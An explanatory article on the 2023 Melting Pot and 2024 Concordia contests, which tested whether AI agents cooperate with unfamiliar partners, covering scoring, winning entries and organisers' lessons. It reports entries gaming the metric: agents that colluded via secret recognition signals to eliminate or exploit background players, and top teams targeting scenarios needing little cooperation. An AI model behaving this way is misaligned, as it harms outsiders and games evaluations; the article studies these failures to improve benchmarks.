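# From the 2023 Melting Pot Contest to the 2024 Concordia Contest: testing whether AI agents cooperate with strangers

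## What were the two contests trying to measure?

The Melting Pot Contest of 2023 and the Concordia Contest of 2024 were research competitions in cooperative AI, a field that studies how AI systems can help people and machines improve their joint welfare. Both took place at NeurIPS, a large annual conference on machine learning. Entrants had much the same task in both, which was to build an agent that cooperates with partners it has never met and whose interests only partly overlap with its own. Most entrants in 2023 trained agents to play games in small pixelated worlds, while the 2024 agents ran on a language model and acted by writing text.

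The Cooperative AI Foundation ran the first contest with colleagues from Google DeepMind and MIT, according to its *Melting Pot Contest 2023* (2023). Its *Concordia Contest 2024* (2024) reports that UC Berkeley and University College London (UCL) joined for the second. Eight of the nine organisers of the 2023 contest also organised the 2024 contest, and the ninth, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, moved to the advisory board.

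The second contest was a planned sequel. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) announced it in *Melting Pot Contest*, their report on the first. It would use language-model agents and run on Concordia, a software library for text-based simulations, and they expected the design lessons of 2023 to apply directly. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) reported on the sequel in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* and placed it in the Melting Pot tradition. In a recap, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* (2025), the organisers said their primary goal was to build a community of researchers who work on cooperation among language models, so measurement was a secondary purpose.

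### Interests that partly overlap

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set the agenda for both contests. It argued that AI research had focused too much on games with a winner and a loser, and it sorted interactions by how far the parties' interests agree. At one extreme are games of pure common interest, where whatever helps one player helps the others, and at the other are games of pure conflict, where one player's gain is always another's loss. Everything in between is a mixed-motive situation, where the parties' goals differ but are not opposed, so all can gain from cooperation but each may be tempted not to cooperate. In a shared fishery, for example, every boat gains by catching more, but all of them lose if the fish run out. Another example is a negotiation in which both sides want a deal but disagree about which one.

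Most situations involve some common interest. If two players have two options each and simply rank the possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and Dafoe and colleagues note that very few of these are pure conflict. Yet many of the field's best-known results came from games of pure conflict such as chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. Dafoe and colleagues also found that around 10 to 15% of the multi-agent citations in papers on machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error from rewards) were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research.

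In a two-player game of pure conflict, a player can compute a strategy that guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. Teamwork is difficult in other ways, but no team member gains by letting the others down. Among strangers with mixed motives, the best action depends on who the strangers are. An agent benefits from being generous to a partner who returns favours but loses if the partner doesn't, and if it distrusts a willing partner, both miss out on a gain. The agent has to work out which kind of partner it faces during the game.

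Agents that train only with each other don't learn to do this. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained some agents on their own reward and others on the reward of the whole group. In two coordination games, two of the three types of group-minded agent did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but fell closer to random play when they met strangers. They had practised only with cooperators, and defectors exploited them. But in the game Clean Up, only group-minded agents learned to do significantly better than random. Leibo and colleagues concluded that a good agent would need to balance selfishness and generosity depending on the circumstances, which is harder to train than either disposition alone.

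### Cooperative intelligence

The organisers wanted to measure *cooperative intelligence*, which they defined as how well an agent can reach its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and many partners. They adapted the idea from *Universal Intelligence*, in which Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for common ground in ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them by psychologists. The common idea they found was that an individual interacts with an environment, has a goal there, and must adapt to circumstances that nobody could fully foresee. They condensed this into the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

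Trivedi and colleagues added two things to Legg and Hutter's standard of intelligence: a range of partners and a condition about social welfare. The range of partners matters because an agent that does well in many worlds, but only with the companions it trained with, has not shown much social ability. The welfare condition changes the concept more. An extortionist who gets its way everywhere, with everyone, would count as highly intelligent by Legg and Hutter's standard, but not as cooperatively intelligent. The 2023 organisers defined social welfare as the sum of all players' rewards. They chose this for simplicity and did not claim that it is the best way to add up people's interests.

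Dafoe and colleagues named four things that cooperation draws on: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and institutions such as norms and laws. One of their examples is a car that needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver may make room, but only if the first car can commit to moving on rather than staying in the gap.

But the same abilities also serve coercion, which means getting something from others by threats or force. An agent that understands its partner's needs also knows its partner's weaknesses. Learning to send messages that others believe also helps an agent deceive them, and whatever makes a promise credible can make a threat credible too. At a seminar in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022), Jesse Clifton, later an organiser of both contests, and Sammy Martin argued that the Foundation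 should therefore concentrate on skills that reliably improve social welfare. They called this *differential progress* on cooperative intelligence. Trivedi and colleagues took it as the aim of the 2023 contest, "to the extent that this is possible".

It remains unclear how far AI agents' cooperative skills can be improved without also improving their ability to coerce. Dafoe and colleagues suggested some skills that might favour cooperation. One is the use of cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody, because a listener who keeps losing by them can ignore them. Another is making contracts that bind every party, as opposed to one-sided commitments. But they also pointed out that punishment often sustains cooperation, and that a contract works by exposing its signatories to a penalty, so an agent with no coercive ability might cooperate badly. They still saw reason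 for optimism, because if everyone gets better at coercion, the gains tend to cancel out, as they do when two chess rivals both train, whereas gains in cooperation add up. This depends on the skills spreading widely, which is not guaranteed. The Cooperative AI Foundation still invites research on the question in its funding priorities, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, where it also distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. Contest scores are mostly evidence of what a system can do, since every entrant was trying to win.

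### The shared test

Both contests took the structure of their test from Melting Pot, the suite of games that Leibo and colleagues released in 2021. Leibo and colleagues explain the problem using the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company does not know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival makes or, if they sell well, most of the traffic. Its cars have to drive well in both cases, alongside drivers they never met in training.

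The *substrate* is the world and its rules, without the agents. The *focal agents* are the agents a contestant submits, and only their performance counts towards the score. The organisers supply the other agents, called the *background population*. A *scenario* combines a substrate, a background population and a number of focal agents. In *resident mode*, the focal agents are the majority, and the scenario tests whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers join them. In *visitor mode*, they are the minority and have to fit in with the customs of others.

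The organisers of such a test need strangers with known habits. In Melting Pot, they trained these strangers by reinforcement learning, with special rewards for the behaviour they wanted, and then combined several behaviours using short if-then scripts. They watched each candidate play 10 to 30 episodes and rejected those that had not learned the intended behaviour. For the 2024 contest, Smith and colleagues describe background players that follow common human patterns, including naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation.

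Contestants could practise on a public set of scenarios, but the final ranking came from *held-out scenarios*, which they could not inspect while building their agents, just as test data is usually kept separate from training data. In 2023 the held-out scenarios kept the same worlds and changed only the agents' partners. The 2024 organisers also varied the time and place of each story and the number of players, so an agent could fail for reasons that had little to do with its partners.

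The 2023 score was the *per-capita return*, the average reward of the focal agents in a scenario. Trivedi and colleagues then defined cooperative intelligence as the average of that quantity over a whole collection of scenarios:

CI(F) = ∫ R̄(F(M) | S) dP(S)

Here F is the contestant's training method, M is a substrate, F(M) is the group of focal agents that the method produces for that substrate, R̄ is their per-capita return in scenario S, and P is the probability distribution from which the scenarios come. Social welfare enters the formula only through P, because the organisers restricted themselves to scenarios in which an agent can reach its goals while promoting welfare. But such a scenario can also let an agent score highly without cooperating. Smith and colleagues stated a stricter condition for 2024: a focal agent should do well if, and only if, it takes the opportunities for mutual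 gain that come up. Reward is a fair measure of cooperation in scenarios that meet this condition.

### A worked case: Clean Up

One of the four substrates in the 2023 contest was Clean Up, a game for seven players. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), which describes an expanded version of the suite, gives the rules. Players earn one point for each apple they collect in an orchard. Pollution builds up in a nearby river at a constant rate. The dirtier the river, the more slowly the apples grow, and past a certain level of pollution they stop growing. Any player can clean the river, but only at close range, so they have to leave the orchard while the others can keep collecting apples. Players can also fire a beam that removes whoever it hits from the game for 50 steps.

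Everyone needs a clean river, but each player would earn more in the short run if somebody else did the cleaning. How a focal agent should act depends on the other players, as four of the scenarios show.

| Focal agents | Background population | What works for the focal agents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 visitors | 4 altruists who clean a great deal and rarely eat | Eat, and leave the cleaning alone |
| 4 residents | 3 free riders who never clean | Clean together, then get back to the orchard |
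| 3 visitors | 4 players who alternate between 200 steps of cleaning and 200 of eating | Clean while the others eat |
| 6 residents | 1 player who cleans only when at least two others do | Have at least two agents clean some of the time |

A submitted agent that never cleans would do very well among the four altruists, and by the organisers' standard it should, because the river is already clean, the altruists hardly touch the apples, and total welfare is highest if the visitors eat them. But if four copies of the same agent play with three free riders, nobody cleans, the pollution passes the threshold, the apples stop growing and all seven players stop earning rewards. Trivedi and colleagues make the general point that one agent who takes too much from a shared resource may do no harm in a large group, while many who do so at once can be disastrous.

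An agent that always cleans fails differently, because its work is wasted among the altruists and only grows apples for others to eat among the free riders. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that the four residents all clean at the same time, so that the apples grow faster than three free riders can eat them before the cleaners return.

A fixed division of labour doesn't solve the problem either, because the test draws each focal agent independently from the contestant's population. A population of seven in which two agents always clean and five always eat might do well as a team. But if the organisers draw four agents from it, the chance that none of them is a cleaner is (5/7)⁴, or about 26%. Leibo and colleagues designed the test to penalise this kind of specialisation because they wanted agents that could do whichever job the others were leaving undone.

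In the scenario with the altruists, an agent that has noticed the river is clean gets the same score as one that would never clean it. Only the other scenarios can distinguish the two. Use of the beam is harder to judge. The Foundation counted punishing defectors among the cooperative behaviours it hoped to see, and a player can use the beam to drive a free rider back to work. But a player can also use it to get rid of a rival for the apples, and this can also raise the score, which counts only the focal agents' own reward.

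## What did the 2023 Melting Pot Contest find?

Eight of the 23 teams in the final scored above the best earlier results on Melting Pot, and the winning team used hand-written rules and no machine learning. But Trivedi and colleagues found that the highest-scoring agents often cooperated with each other at the expense of the strangers they met. Both results depend a lot on the games and on how the organisers turned rewards into a ranking.

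### The four games

The organisers chose Clean Up and three other games from a suite of more than 50. In each game, players see only the part of the map around them. Agapiou and colleagues describe the rules.

*Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena* has eight players and is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Players walk around collecting green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. A player settles a round by firing a beam at another player. Two cooperators get 3 points each, and two defectors get 1 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Players who hold both colours play a mixed strategy, so three red resources and one green count as three-quarters defection.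 After a round, both players leave the game for 50 steps and return with one resource of each colour.

In *Allelopathic Harvest*, sixteen players share 348 berry plants, initially 116 each of red, green and blue. Players can replant unripe berries in another colour. At each step an unripe berry ripens with probability 5 × 10⁻⁶ × b, where b is the number of plants of its colour, so berries would ripen three times as fast if everyone settled on one colour. But half of the players get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other. Planting also takes time that a player could spend eating.

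*Territory: Rooms* starts nine players in separate rooms, where they earn rewards from the walls they paint in their own colour. Players can keep to their own rooms, or they can break through walls, permanently destroying them, and use a beam to permanently remove a neighbour. Agapiou and colleagues point out that an invader may gain a lot but leaves its own room undefended, so a single invasion can set off a wider conflict.

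### From rewards to a ranking

The organisers calculated the per-capita return in a scenario as

R̄ = (1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ E[Rᵢ]

where m is the number of focal agents, E[Rᵢ] is the expected reward of player i, and cᵢ is 1 if that player is a focal agent and 0 if it belongs to the background population. The contest could only estimate cooperative intelligence, the average of R̄ over a whole distribution of scenarios, because it used a limited set of them.

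An apple in Clean Up and a wall in Territory: Rooms aren't worth the same number of points, so the organisers rescaled the return in each scenario:

score = (R̄ − worst baseline) / (best baseline − worst baseline)

The baselines were the agents that Agapiou and colleagues had tested in 2022. They included an agent that acts at random and "exploiters", which had trained on the scenario being scored. A score of 1.0 means an entry matched the best of these agents. According to AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, scores could fall below 0 or above 1, and the final score was an average within each game and then across the four games. Each game therefore counted for a quarter of the total, however many scenarios it had.

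The leaderboard at first used a slightly different scale, with the exploiter always at 1 and the random agent always at 0. The organisers corrected this during the contest, as they announced in AIcrowd's *Evaluation Score Update*, because the exploiter was not the best baseline in every scenario. In the Clean Up scenario with three free riders, for example, Agapiou and colleagues had found that the exploiter did no better than the random agent, so the formula would divide by a number close to zero. The organisers expected the correction to change the scores but not the order of the teams.

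The contest attracted over 600 participants in more than 100 teams, according to Trivedi and colleagues, and ran in three phases between August and November 2023.

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice generalisation | 12 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final evaluation | 51 held-out, including the previous 12 | 80 | 23 | 8 |

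In the practice phase, teams saw their scores on 12 of the held-out scenarios and had ten days to adjust their entries, so nearly a quarter of the final test was not completely new to them. For the final, each team chose up to three of its existing submissions, and the best one counted.

The order of the top teams does not seem to be due to luck. The 95% confidence intervals for their scores hardly overlapped, and the order stayed the same when Trivedi and colleagues discarded the best and worst quarters of the runs, although the gaps between the teams became much smaller.

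### The winning entry

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote a separate set of rules for each game. Its agents used breadth-first search, a standard way to find the shortest path, to reach their goals while avoiding obstacles and the areas that background players could hit with their beams.

In Allelopathic Harvest, the agents went to the nearest ripe berry. If there was none, they replanted the nearest unripe berry of another colour as red, and if a green player came within range on the way, they zapped it. (The team also submitted a version that preferred green.)

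Under the rules for Clean Up, all the focal agents first walked to the west wall and lined up side by side. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others became full-time apple harvesters, while any agent that had failed to reach the wall became an extra cleaner. A cleaner left for the orchard if it had seen no pollution for 20 steps or enough other players in the water. It went back if it had seen no apples for three steps. This largely solved the problem of dividing labour among randomly drawn agents, because every agent had the same rules and took its job from where it was standing.

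The agents also had to know who was on their side. They couldn't send messages, but they could signal through their actions. In Territory: Rooms, every focal agent started with the same fixed routine of turning and firing the beam that claims walls. A neighbour that did not perform the routine had to be a background player. Since an agent could typically see only four of the other eight players at the start, the team added a later greeting in which two players each had to fire the claiming beam when they first came into view of each other. A player that fired it more than eight times was identified as a background player, because a focal agent had at most eight others to greet.

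From step 70, the agents broke through walls to take areas that were unclaimed or belonged to background players. They attacked any background player they could reach, and they timed their moves to the delay before that player could fire again.

Trivedi and colleagues say this approach worked because the games were simple enough for the team to watch its agents play, see what went wrong and change the agents' rules to fix it. They thought trained agents might have had the advantage in a game with more complicated rules.

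### The entries that learned

The other successful entries included several that trained their agents. Team Tess-v1 used *reward shaping*, which adds rewards during training for steps that lead towards the real goal. In Clean Up, a simple bonus for cleaning might teach an agent to clean pointlessly, so the team recorded who had cleaned in the last ten steps and rewarded them only when somebody ate an apple. The agents then had to learn where cleaning was useful. In Allelopathic Harvest, the team's first version gave 1 point for eating a berry and 1 for zapping, and so removing, a player that planted any colour but red. The agents zapped too often, so the team halved that reward and raised the one for eating.

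Team rookie trained its agents cooperatively on the sum of all their rewards, using an algorithm that splits the total into a value for each agent's contribution, and added some hand-written strategies. One strategy was meant to turn the focal agents in Allelopathic Harvest blue, an unpopular colour, so that they could recognise each other. But the team had mixed up red and blue in its software and discovered this only on the last day, so it did badly in that game.

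Trivedi and colleagues found that hand-coded entries harmed background agents more than trained ones did. The teams that trained their agents did not always have kinder aims. Team MeltingTeam thought the ideal strategy in the prisoner's dilemma game was to cooperate with focal agents and defect against everyone else, but it trained its agents to cooperate with everybody because it could not easily teach them to distinguish the two groups using images. Team rookie also wanted its agents to treat insiders and outsiders differently, and in Territory: Rooms it had them identify each other by how they painted their walls.

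Hand-written rules do not have to produce a hostile agent either. Under team monkey_king's rules for the prisoner's dilemma game, agents tried to cooperate and switched to defection only after others had defected repeatedly. In Territory: Rooms, the team's agents spent the first 100 steps painting and guarding their own rooms, but they later became more aggressive and eventually invaded rooms whose walls were mostly unclaimed. The scoring rule therefore seems likely to have caused much of the hostility. It gave teams a reason to favour their own agents over strangers, and hand-coding made this easier.

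### Cooperation against outsiders

Before the contest, the organisers wrote in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* that agents would have to cooperate to achieve a high per-capita return. To check this, Trivedi and colleagues watched videos of the top 12 submissions and compared the returns of each team's own (focal) agents with those of the background agents. Teams whose focal agents did well often left the background agents with low returns.

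Their clearest example comes from Territory: Rooms. Two focal agents worked together to remove the only background agent, then divided the territory peacefully between themselves. The score rewarded their coordination and peaceful division but did not count the background agent's loss.

The organisers could have foreseen this from the description of the game. One of the public scenarios has eight focal agents and a visitor that does nothing, and Agapiou and colleagues had noted that any player could easily remove the visitor, leaving more territory for the rest. They meant to test whether the focal agents could stay at peace with each other after gaining that territory, but the scenario also gave a team that cared only about its score a strong incentive to remove the visitor.

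Trivedi and colleagues describe a milder case in Clean Up, where the background agents would start cleaning if a focal agent did. The focal agents lined up to recognise each other, cleaned just long enough to get the background agents started, then left the work to them and only ate apples. The organisers did not consider this necessarily antisocial, and it does take some understanding of how the strangers behave.

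Background agents had no way to learn the winning team's greeting or join its group, so a willing cooperator would fail the check just as an aggressor would. The contest was meant to test whether agents can tell these two apart, and the greeting let the winning team's agents play without making that distinction. Recognition signals can be defended as a form of cooperation, since people also trust those they know more than strangers, but people can get to know each other, which the background agents had no way to do.

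### What the average score hid

Trivedi and colleagues also tried to find out what each entry was good at. They labelled each scenario by its game, whether the focal agents were residents or visitors, and whether it required defence or flexibility. For eight submissions, they then used a statistical model called a *measurement layout* to estimate a separate ability for each label. The model compares each ability with what the scenario requires, converts the difference into a chance of success and multiplies these chances together, so one serious weakness is enough to lower the predicted score.

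The winner had high estimates for visiting, defence and flexibility, but the lowest of the eight for the prisoner's dilemma game. Team 11 was weak almost everywhere but had the highest estimate for Allelopathic Harvest. These profiles are rough, because the model had only 51 scenarios for each submission. When the researchers held back a tenth of the scenarios and used the model to predict their scores, the average squared error was 0.025, compared with 0.042 when they predicted each team's average every time. A machine-learning model that gives no ability profile had a lower error of 0.012.

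The winner was probably weak in the prisoner's dilemma game because of its rules for collecting resources. Its agents collected red resources whenever they could see any, and they interacted after picking up two of the same colour. Together with the starting resources, this gave them three red and one green. When two such agents meet, each earns about 1.7 points, while two agents that had collected green would earn about 2.7 each. Against a player that had collected green, the red strategy earns about 3.6. So the winner's agents could do well against naive cooperators but did badly against each other, and in this game the team had given them no signal for recognising each other.

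An entry could win despite a weakness like this because the contest averaged scores, so high scores could offset low ones. Suppose one team scores 1.8 and 1.7 in two games and 0.5 in each of the other two. Its average of 1.125 beats that of a team that scores 1.1 in all four, even though the first team fell far short of the baseline in half of the games. Scores also had no upper limit. If the baselines in a scenario ranged only from 10 to 12 points, an entry that earned 20 would score 5.0, enough to make up for poor results in several other scenarios. In the actual contest, the top two teams did extremely well in a few games and very badly in others.

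In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), all five of whom had also worked on the contest report, used the contest data to study prosocial abilities. They found that the top entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that did not require these abilities, and that some lower-scoring entries were better at cooperating. They suspect that at least one top team had aimed for the scenarios where cooperation made little difference.

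Those teams may have acted correctly in such scenarios. Visitors to the altruists in Clean Up, for example, are right to leave the cleaning to them. But if scenarios of this kind decide the ranking, a high rank is weak evidence of cooperative ability. The finding depends on the researchers' labels for what each scenario requires, and Tešić and colleagues recommend making the labels more complete and less repetitive.

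### Three lessons

Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons for future contests. One was that they had overlooked hand-coded entries. They had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, which is reasonable if the agents only train with each other. But people who write rules by hand can read the description of the test and look for loopholes, and the contest did not restrict how teams built their agents.

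They also concluded that they should have ranked the teams separately in each game, so that nobody could win by excelling in only a few. A large margin would then give no advantage, since first place counts the same with a score of 1.8 as with 1.2. Ranking this way works best with many entrants. If the two teams in the invented example were the only entrants, they would tie with two first places each, but in a field of 23 the uneven team could drop close to last place in its two bad games.

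The organisers suspected that a lack of variety in the test had made the problem worse, because the held-out scenarios may have been more like the public ones than intended. Teams could then tune their agents to the public scenarios and expect much of that work to carry over. The test also had two mistakes. The software's release notes, collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of dm-meltingpot*, list a Clean Up scenario that used the wrong background agent and a Territory: Rooms scenario that was an exact copy of another. The developers later fixed the first and deleted the second. The duplicate gave one situation double weight within its game and probably left the final with 50 distinct scenarios rather than 51. The notes don't include a corrected ranking, but two faulty scenarios can hardly explain a pattern that appeared across several games and teams.

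The remaining lesson was to use several measures of social welfare. The organisers defined welfare as the total reward of all players, but even a ranking by that total might have missed what happened in Territory: Rooms. If two agents remove a third and repaint its walls, the total can stay about the same while the third loses everything. The background agents' average return would reveal the loss, and a measure of inequality would show whether it fell mostly on a few of them. Agapiou and colleagues had suggested adding both measures to the main score in 2022, but the contest ranked entrants only on the focal agents' return.

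## What changed when language-model agents took over?

The 2024 contest kept the division into substrates, focal agents and background players, but it replaced the pixel games with stories in which agents write in plain English what they want to say or do. Contestants submitted one program that wraps around a language model chosen by the organisers, instead of a separate agent for each game. The organisers explained the change in the contest's abstract, *The Concordia Contest* (NeurIPS). They expected more people to use personal agents built on language models, and they thought it would soon be critically important that such agents can cooperate with a wide range of people and machines.

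### How Concordia works

Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, introduced Concordia as a tool for simulating social life, such as an election in a small town. They took the format from tabletop role-playing games like Dungeons and Dragons, where players say what their characters attempt and a Game Master describes what happens. In Concordia, the Game Master is a program built on a language model. The simulation runs in a loop:

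1. The Game Master sends an agent an observation, a short text about what its character can see or hear.
2. The agent stores the observation in its memory and writes what its character attempts to do.
3. The Game Master decides what comes of the attempt and records it in an event statement.
4. The Game Master updates the quantities that the simulation tracks, such as each character's money, and sends new observations to the characters who would have noticed the event.

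Vezhnevets and colleagues call the tracked quantities *grounded variables*. The Game Master checks actions against them, so it can stop characters from spending money they do not have. It also decides what happens when two characters attempt incompatible actions.

Both the attempt and its outcome are samples from a language model, p:

a ~ p(· | f(z))

e ~ p(· | g(w), a)

Here a is the action, e is the event, z is the agent's summary of its situation, and w is the Game Master's summary of the world. The functions f and g turn these summaries into prompts. Both steps involve sampling, so the same attempt can turn out differently when the simulation runs again.

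A full record of a character's life would soon be too long for a prompt, so the agent has *components*, each of which searches the memory and summarizes one subject, such as the character's plans or finances. A typical agent answers three questions that Vezhnevets and colleagues took from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person the character is, and what such a person would do here. The contest's starter notebook was named after these questions.

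An agent of this kind does what seems fitting for its character, and Vezhnevets and colleagues stress that it does not make decisions by optimising. This suited the task in one way. *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), an announcement from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, called for agents that could role-play as people in groups that include strangers. But the contest also ranked agents by their rewards, so contestants had to build role-players that also pursued their own interests.

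### A round of Haggling

The *Haggling* substrate is set in Fruitville, where two to four merchants negotiate over the price of fruit. Smith and colleagues quote from a game in which one contestant's agent played Maeve Parsnipvale, selling apples to a merchant called Linnea.

At each turn, the agent receives an observation about the conversation so far and writes Maeve's next remark, which the Game Master turns into an event for Linnea to observe. Maeve admits that the apples are bruised but suggests they would make a delicious pie. She says she paid two coins for each apple and would accept one and a half. Linnea apparently offers one coin, since Maeve replies that one is a bit low and proposes one and a quarter, and the two then reach an agreement. A reward model, also based on a language model, turns the Game Master's account of the outcome into a score.

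To see why this is a mixed-motive situation, suppose an apple really cost the seller 1 coin and the buyer can resell it for 2. At a price of 1.25, the seller gains 0.25 and the buyer gains 0.75. Both merchants gain at any price between 1 and 2, and neither gains without a deal, but whatever one gains from a change in price, the other loses. Politeness doesn't guarantee a deal. In another game, an agent playing Ivy Mossheart praised the fruit and made small, respectful counteroffers, but the negotiation failed.

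The 2023 game engine counted apples, whereas a 2024 score depended on a language model's reading of a conversation. Smith and colleagues say that rerunning the contest requires access to only one small model, which implies that the Game Master ran on that model too. A mistake by the Game Master could therefore change the score of an agent that had negotiated well.

### The other four stories

In *Reality Show*, characters play a series of small games, alternating between discussing strategy and committing to a decision. The games are the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. In Chicken, each player wants the other to give way, but both do badly if neither does. In Stag Hunt, two players gain most by hunting together, but a player whose partner deserts would have done better alone.

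In *Labor Collective Action*, workers decide each day whether to strike. If enough do, their boss comes under pressure to raise everyone's wages, but anyone who keeps working earns money in the meantime. In *State Formation*, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders. They must also satisfy influential people at home and deliver what they promised. *Pub Coordination* has the mildest conflict. Friends want to meet at the same pub but have different favourites, and a pub may turn out to be closed.

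The organisers labelled each substrate with the skills they thought it required, and they included persuasion for every substrate except Haggling. The 2023 contest could hardly have tested persuasion, because its agents had no way to talk.

Vezhnevets and colleagues warned that simply asking a language model to play the prisoner's dilemma is not a valid test, because its training data includes countless papers about the game. They noted that many researchers consider the test valid if a different story disguises the game. All five substrates have such a story, but a model may still recognise a well-known game from its payoffs.

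### One scaffold and one model

Each contestant submitted a *scaffold*, the code around a language model that manages its memory, prompts and reasoning steps. Smith and colleagues write the complete agent as

π ≡ LLM(f(o))

where o is the observation, f is the scaffold, LLM is the language model and π is the agent's policy, meaning its way of choosing actions. The formula simplifies things a little, since a scaffold could call the model more than once before acting. It could also keep records, do calculations and enforce logical rules.

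The organisers gave every team the same model, the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. They found that it performed better for its cost than the Llama and Mistral models they had considered. Because no team could win by paying for a better model, differences between the entries had to come from their scaffolds. Using a cheap model also allowed more people to take part. The organisers kept the cost of the evaluation predictable by limiting the number of calls an agent could make at each step and the amount of text in each call.

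The results come from only one small model. If an agent forgot its goal halfway through a negotiation, the contest could not show whether a better scaffold or a stronger model would have prevented it. Contestants also reported in a survey that changes to the evaluation model during the contest had disrupted their baselines, and the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged that it was difficult to run a contest on software that was still changing.

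### The veil of ignorance

Contestants had to design their agents behind what the organisers called a *veil of ignorance*, the philosopher John Rawls's phrase for a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. Contestants did not know the exact situation their agent would face or how its partners would behave. They also could not plan for a particular character, because each copy of an agent received its own memories, personality and social position.

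But contestants could practise on public scenarios from the same five substrates as the test, and Smith and colleagues had told them how the protocol defined cooperation.

In Melting Pot, Agapiou and colleagues kept the substrate familiar to isolate the effect of unfamiliar partners. The 2024 test also varied the setting and the number of players, which is probably closer to what a deployed agent would face. But if an agent that bargained well with one familiar merchant does badly with three strangers in another town, the cause could be the strangers, the larger group or the new setting. To find out which, the organisers would have to change one of these at a time.

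| | Melting Pot Contest 2023 | Concordia Contest 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Trained policies or hand-written rules | Scaffold around Gemma 2 |
| Observation | Image of 88 × 88 pixels showing the nearby map | Text in English |
| Communication | Only through actions in the game | Free conversation |
| Submission | One population of agents for each of four games | One scaffold for all five substrates |
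| Held out | Partners | Partners, time and place, number of players |
| Test scenarios | 51 | 14 |
| Score | Focal agents' average reward, rescaled against earlier agents | Individual returns from a reward model |
| Ranking | Average across the four games | Elo ratings, then a cross-play round |

The 2024 test varied more things but had far fewer scenarios, averaging under three per substrate compared with about 13 in 2023. Scores from the two contests are not comparable, because the 2023 scores were relative to earlier agents. Smith and colleagues analyzed the 2024 results by rescaling scores between the lowest and highest theoretically possible in each scenario, so 1 would be a perfect score.

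### What the organisers did about the lessons of 2023

The team that won the 2023 contest had hand-written a separate set of rules for each game, which the organisers had not expected. The organisers still allowed hand-coding in 2024, and every entry was partly hand-written, because a scaffold is itself code. But the Cooperative AI Foundation required a single agent for all scenarios, which made separate rules for each substrate harder to write. Fixed rules are also much harder to write for conversations than for moves on a grid. A scaffold could still look for a word such as "strike" in its observations and switch to a matching strategy, but finalists had to share their source code with the organisers, who could check for such tricks.

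Trivedi and colleagues had also regretted ranking teams by an average, because a few very high scores could make up for failures elsewhere. The 2024 announcement again promised a ranking by average returns, but the published ranking uses Elo, a rating system best known from chess. The reason that Smith and colleagues give is that random differences in the settings made raw scores hard to compare. In the standard form of Elo, the expected result of agent A against agent B is

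E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. Agents gain points when they do better than expected and lose points when they do worse. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected win rate of about 64%.

Elo uses only wins and losses, so a huge margin in one scenario counts no more than a narrow win. But an agent with uneven results can still rank high. An agent that beat everyone in three substrates and lost to everyone in the other two would win 60% of its comparisons if each substrate counted equally, so it would probably rank above an agent that beat 55% of its rivals in every substrate. Ranking the agents separately in each substrate, as Trivedi and colleagues had recommended, would show this unevenness. Switching to Elo may have made little difference in practice, since Smith and colleagues found that the Elo ratings closely matched the order by average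 score.

A single rating also hides cycles, in which agent A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. To check for cycles, the organisers recalculated the ranking with several voting methods. *Copeland's method* counts how many rivals an agent beats head-to-head. *Ranked Pairs* accepts the clearest head-to-head results first and ignores any later result that would create a cycle.

The 2023 organisers had suspected that their held-out scenarios were too similar to the public ones. In 2024 they varied the stories and included some background populations that offered no real opportunity to cooperate, to see whether agents would adapt. They also added a *cross-play* round, in which agents from different contestants play together in the same scenario. The five best entries and a baseline agent took part, so the finalists met strangers that the organisers had not designed.

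### Cooperation and individual returns

Trivedi and colleagues' remaining recommendation was to use several measures of social welfare. Smith and colleagues do define a more direct measure of cooperation. They classify the strategies in each scenario as cooperative or non-cooperative, and the ideal score is the proportion of all agents present, including the background players, that cooperate. This avoids comparing one agent's welfare with another's.

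The contest itself ranked agents by their individual returns. The organisers assumed that the two measures would agree, because they had designed the scenarios so that an agent had to cooperate skilfully to do well. Whether the measures agree depends on each scenario's details. Suppose that five workers are deciding whether to strike, a day's wage is 2 coins, and three strikers are enough to win a raise worth 3 coins to everyone. If three background players are already striking and one is not, a visiting agent that joins the strike raises the proportion of cooperators from 60% to 80%, but gets 3 coins instead of the 5 it would get by going to work.

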